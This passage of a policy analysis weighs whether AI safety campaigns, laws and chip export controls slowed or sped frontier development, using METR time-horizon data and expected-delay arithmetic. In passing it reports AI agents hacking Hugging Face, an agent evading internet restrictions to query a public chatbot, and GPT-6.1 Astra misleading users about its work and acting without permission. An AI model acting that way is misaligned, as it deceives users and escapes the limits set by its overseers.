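The Humans First letter could not have been the origin of the May order, because Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published it on May 18, about two weeks after officials had started briefing companies on their plans. It could still have encouraged Trump to sign in June, because it showed that prominent supporters such as Steve Bannon wanted tougher rules. Other signatories included people from the Alliance for Secure AI and FLI, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*.

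Support of this kind may also have hurt the order. One source dismissed the May draft as something wanted by "doomers", a derogatory term for people who worry about AI catastrophes. The draft was much weaker than anything Humans First or FLI had asked for, but association with them may have made it easier to attack.

A published proposal by Kevin Frazier and Dean Ball seems more likely to have had an influence. They wanted a period in which the government could "kick the tires" of a new model, and Frazier notes the similarity to the May draft. Ball, a former White House adviser, would have known whom to send the proposal to. But the two agree only broadly, and the Commerce Department already had agreements with developers to test models before release, so officials could have reached the same idea by extending their own programme.

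AVERI and other groups had also promoted the outside audits that the accord includes, and the FRONTIER Act had included them in July. However, the accord's four layers closely resemble how listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board, so any corporate lawyer could have suggested them. Jay Clayton, the former SEC chairman whom Trump put in charge of the task force five days after the signing, has also pointed to finance as a model for AI.

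METR and Redwood had the most valuable access, because OpenAI let them study what its models had done. Their August report gave legislators and the public an account of the hack that did not come only from the company. The report came too late to trigger the first reactions in Congress, where members introduced the FRONTIER Act and a kill-switch bill within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. Encode had a different kind of access and helped organise the July letter from frontier developers' employees, two months before their bosses called for a slower pace. The letter may have made it easier for Amodei and Altman to speak, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

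Without any of these organisations, Mythos would still have alarmed the White House and OpenAI's agents would still have hacked Hugging Face. Trump would probably still have preferred a voluntary deal with the companies to a law. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg had more visible influence through three phone calls than any policy organisation had all year, though even they changed little in the final order.

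The third layer could give some of the organisations a larger role from January if companies choose nonprofits as their outside evaluators. That would be awkward for METR because it refuses developers' money, and the accord leaves each company to find and presumably pay its own auditor.

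## Whether frontier development slowed or sped up

Frontier development sped up in 2026, the year California's frontier law took effect and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. None of the laws or campaigns in the six cases has had a visible effect on the pace. However, a delay of a month or two would be very hard to detect in the available data, so the lack of a visible effect is only weak evidence that they caused no delay.

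### Four measures of pace

The oldest measure is training compute. At its recent growth rate of four- to fivefold a year, a one-month delay would leave the largest training run 11 to 13% smaller than it would have been. But training compute doesn't measure gains from better algorithms.

OpenAI proposed another measure, log-perplexity, in November 2026. It reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower score is better. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's scores barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress in that period came from later stages of training. Someone relying on perplexity alone might have thought OpenAI had paused.

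Release dates are easy to find, but they miss models that a company uses only internally. They can also make development look faster than it is, because a company can shorten the gaps between releases by making smaller improvements. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models later that month, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026).

Time horizons measure what models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to how long the task takes people. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts 50% success. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they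 can do, so an agent with a 27-hour horizon does not work for 27 hours.

In early 2025 METR estimated that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported that public models had reached time horizons of 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

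### Evidence of acceleration

The most detailed evidence comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. They concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

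METR found that progress on Anthropic's internal index of test results was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, so public releases alone would have understated the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. In METR's favour, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities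 accelerated* also found acceleration on three metrics, though mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers.

A different objection is that tests exaggerate what models can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. That is a good reason not to take the 27-hour figure literally. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows rapid improvement on real work too. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

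Anthropic's acceleration dates from October 2025, just after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, but that timing doesn't show that the law doubled Anthropic's speed. The same reasoning applies to a slowdown that follows a law.

### What a one-month delay would look like

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a delay of *m* months would reduce a 27-hour horizon to:

*27 × 2^(−m/3.6) hours*

| Delay | Time horizon |
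|---|---:|
| None | 27 hours |
| 1 month | 22 hours |
| 3.6 months | 13.5 hours |
| 6 months | 8.5 hours |

The difference between 27 and 22 hours is small compared with METR's past margins of error. In January, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. The top of that range is 2.3 times the estimate, a gap of more than four months of progress at the current pace. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. That range covers more than a year of progress.

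METR's November tasks should help, because METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its earlier tasks. But long tasks are expensive to calibrate. As of January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others would take.

The trend in time horizons across many models is more reliable than the estimate for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. Unfortunately, a single one-month delay would move the whole trend line a month to the right and barely change the doubling time.

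A lasting slowdown would change the slope, but only a large one would be noticeable. If a law made development 10% slower, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 4, and horizons would grow eightfold in a year instead of tenfold. METR's January estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, with a range from 107 to 161, or between nearly elevenfold and fivefold growth a year. The estimate had been 165 days with METR's previous set of tasks and a larger group of models, so changing the test made more difference than many laws would.

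The time-horizon scale can also make progress appear to speed up or slow down. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons could rise quickly across the easier range without developers working any faster.

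### The letter asking for a six-month pause

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If developers did not agree quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

No major developer announced a pause. In April Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time", but he said this to dismiss the letter. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his AI company xAI the same month.

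The letter may have slowed development even though time horizons kept growing. If they doubled every seven months with the letter but would have doubled every six without it, a chart would still show steady growth. METR notes that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The letter might have caused this, but so might many other things, such as the difficulty of getting chips or the time it took to find new training methods.

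Evidence that a lab postponed a training run or changed its budget would be more convincing than any trend. Altman's remark is the closest public evidence, but it is weak, because almost three years had separated GPT-3 from GPT-4 and OpenAI might have waited before training GPT-5 anyway. The letter probably had little direct effect on training. It may have made politicians more willing to regulate AI, though ChatGPT was already having that effect, and it may also have persuaded investors that AI was worth investing in.

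### Delayed releases and delayed training

Developers have sometimes held back finished models. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, although no law required it to. The White House intervened only afterwards, so government pressure explains part of the delay but not Anthropic's original decision.

Safety groups could claim some indirect credit, since they had long urged developers to test for dangerous abilities and act on the results. But they would need evidence that Anthropic would have released the model without their urging. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so it also had a commercial reason to keep its model from being used in a major cyberattack.

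The restriction limited who could use Mythos, but METR had still published an early estimate of the model's time horizon by May 8. The restriction also didn't stop Anthropic from using the model in its own research.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, and decided not to release the model at all. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* summarises a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs on its own, but it sometimes misled users about what it had done, carried on without asking permission, and used outside tools when that could be risky.

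OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* mentions that the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. Users therefore got a successor less than two months after the planned launch.

Jain said the model failed OpenAI's own standards, which is plausible because OpenAI gave up a product by making the decision. But the company had other reasons to be careful. Florida had been suing it since June, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents, and California can fine developers that break their own safety frameworks. Internal legal advice could show whether any of these pressures influenced the decision. No published account attributes the decision even partly to an advocacy group.

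OpenAI's other decision that month is more relevant to the pace of development. A week before the cancellation, it halted training on its most powerful models after an agent found a loophole in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI said the halt did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*. Halting training can delay every model that would have built on the result, whereas cancelling a release or launching late in Europe only keeps a model from customers. The immediate cause of this halt was an accident, and it does not seem to have lasted long enough to show up in any measure. By November OpenAI had an internal model with a better perplexity score than GPT-6.2, though it may have done some of that model's training before the halt.

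Executives' calls for a slower pace have not yet had a visible effect either. METR finished its work at Anthropic less than seven weeks after Dario Amodei's essay, which was too soon to detect a change of course. But Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines" (quoted by Mowshowitz), which suggests that investors should not have expected a change.

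### Did early warnings speed up the race?

Some critics think people who warned about powerful AI did more to speed it up than any later campaign has done to slow it down. A 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which was sympathetic to AI safety, set out the history. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. OpenAI's founders presented it as a safer alternative to leaving AI to others, and its creation probably started a race with DeepMind. Safety researchers then left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which raised $580 million, mostly from people convinced by its focus on safety.

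Altman has supported part of this account. In February 2023 he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have wanted to annoy a critic, but he was in a position to know why he co-founded OpenAI.

Most of these events happened before today's AI policy organisations existed. The main exception is Open Philanthropy, which in 2017 granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. In return, Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, and Open Philanthropy hoped he could influence OpenAI's approach to safety. At the time, Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, his future brother-in-law.

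Open Philanthropy's grant made up more than a fifth of the roughly $135 million in donations that OpenAI later said it had raised as a nonprofit. Microsoft invested far more in 2019, when it put in $1 billion. If the grant sped up development, it did so mainly by helping OpenAI survive and grow until Microsoft invested, and OpenAI might have found another donor.

Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 and published it for anyone to use. Google also had its own chatbot before ChatGPT. This is strong evidence that language models would have arrived without OpenAI, but weak evidence of when. Google had been slow to release its chatbot to the public, and it moved much faster once ChatGPT became popular. OpenAI may well have brought the commercial race forward by a year or more, even if it made little difference to what researchers would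 eventually have discovered.

Defenders of safety-minded companies also care about who leads. Astral Codex Ten asks readers to choose between OpenAI reaching superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 and China in 2048, with dates it admits are made up. Shaming companies for building AI would mostly slow those that respond to shame. Someone who accepts this argument might support a faster company because it is more careful. The argument gives a reason to accept the acceleration but does not rebut the claim that it happened.

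If rivals would soon have built anything that OpenAI and Anthropic built, then founding those companies did little harm. By the same reasoning, a rule that slows them down will do little good unless it slows their rivals too.

### Chip export controls

Chip export controls are meant to slow only some developers. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later.

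Think tanks played a clearer part in this policy than in most of the six cases. In 2020 researchers at CSET argued for controls on chipmaking equipment to keep China dependent on chips from the United States and its allies. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a government body that Eric Schmidt chaired, made similar recommendations in 2021. Ben Buchanan, who helped design the controls, came from CSET.

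The first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from American technology and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines, so the idea did not start with CSET. The 2022 controls also went beyond the equipment controls at the centre of CSET's 2020 argument by covering sales of chips. CSET probably contributed expertise and people to a policy that the government was already moving towards.

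There is good evidence that the controls constrained Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. DeepSeek still built strong models by using its chips efficiently, and the gap between American and Chinese systems narrowed on some tests, though it might have narrowed further without the controls.

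American developers may have gained from the export controls. Nvidia has often had more orders than it could fill, so a chip that it can't sell in China may reach an American buyer sooner. If so, the controls slow development in China while slightly speeding up frontier development. In the long run they could also slow frontier development, because American politicians might accept stricter rules at home if they worried less about China catching up.

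Nvidia lobbied against the controls and succeeded for a time. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that selling more powerful chips to China would shrink America's advantage in computing power. That December, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Huang had a closer relationship with Trump than any think tank did.

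Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent. If Tencent's were all H200s, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second, they could have formed a cluster large enough that Biden's 2023 order would have required an American owner to report it. But none of the approved chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. The number of chips approved therefore overstates how much the change helped Chinese developers.

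US chip export policy was moving back towards restriction by late 2026. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer accused of helping chips reach China, and to six other companies. Members of Congress were trying to add controls to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Leaders of both parties in the House supported some kind of chip restriction.

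A scandal did much to cause this change. American officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset, and Huang briefly lost his job in November before Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him. Think tanks had prepared many of the arguments for tighter controls, but Nvidia won in 2025 even though they were already making those arguments.

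### Expected delay

An organisation that supports a law can estimate how much it slows development with a simple formula:

*expected delay = change in the law's chance of passing × months by which the law would delay development*

Suppose a campaign raises a law's chance of passing from 40% to 45%, and the law would delay the frontier by two months. The expected delay is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 months, or about three days, which would lower a 27-hour time horizon to 26.5 hours. This is an average over a 5% chance that the campaign causes a two-month delay and a 95% chance that it causes none.

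A law that delays one developer may delay the frontier for less time. If a rival outside the law's reach is only three weeks behind the leader, the frontier will start moving again after three weeks, even if the law holds the leader back for longer. If the rival is Chinese, chip controls could make the law more effective by widening that gap.

Under the shield argument, the formula must also subtract any delay lost because a stronger law became less likely. The table uses invented figures for all three situations.

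| Situation | Calculation | Expected delay |
|---|---|---:|
| The law delays the whole frontier by two months | 0.05 × 2 | 0.1 month |
| A rival outside the law is three weeks behind | 0.05 × 0.7 | 0.035 month |
| The campaign also makes a stronger law, with a six-month delay, two points less likely | (0.05 × 2) − (0.02 × 6) | −0.02 month |

In the last row, the campaign speeds up development by about half a day. If it made the stronger law only one percentage point less likely, it would still slow development, by 0.04 months (about a day). A difference of one percentage point in a bill's chances of passing can therefore change the direction of the effect, and nobody can estimate those chances that precisely.

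The dispute over OpenAI's origins matters because of the same arithmetic. If early warnings brought frontier development forward by six months, it would take 60 campaigns like the one in the first row to offset that.
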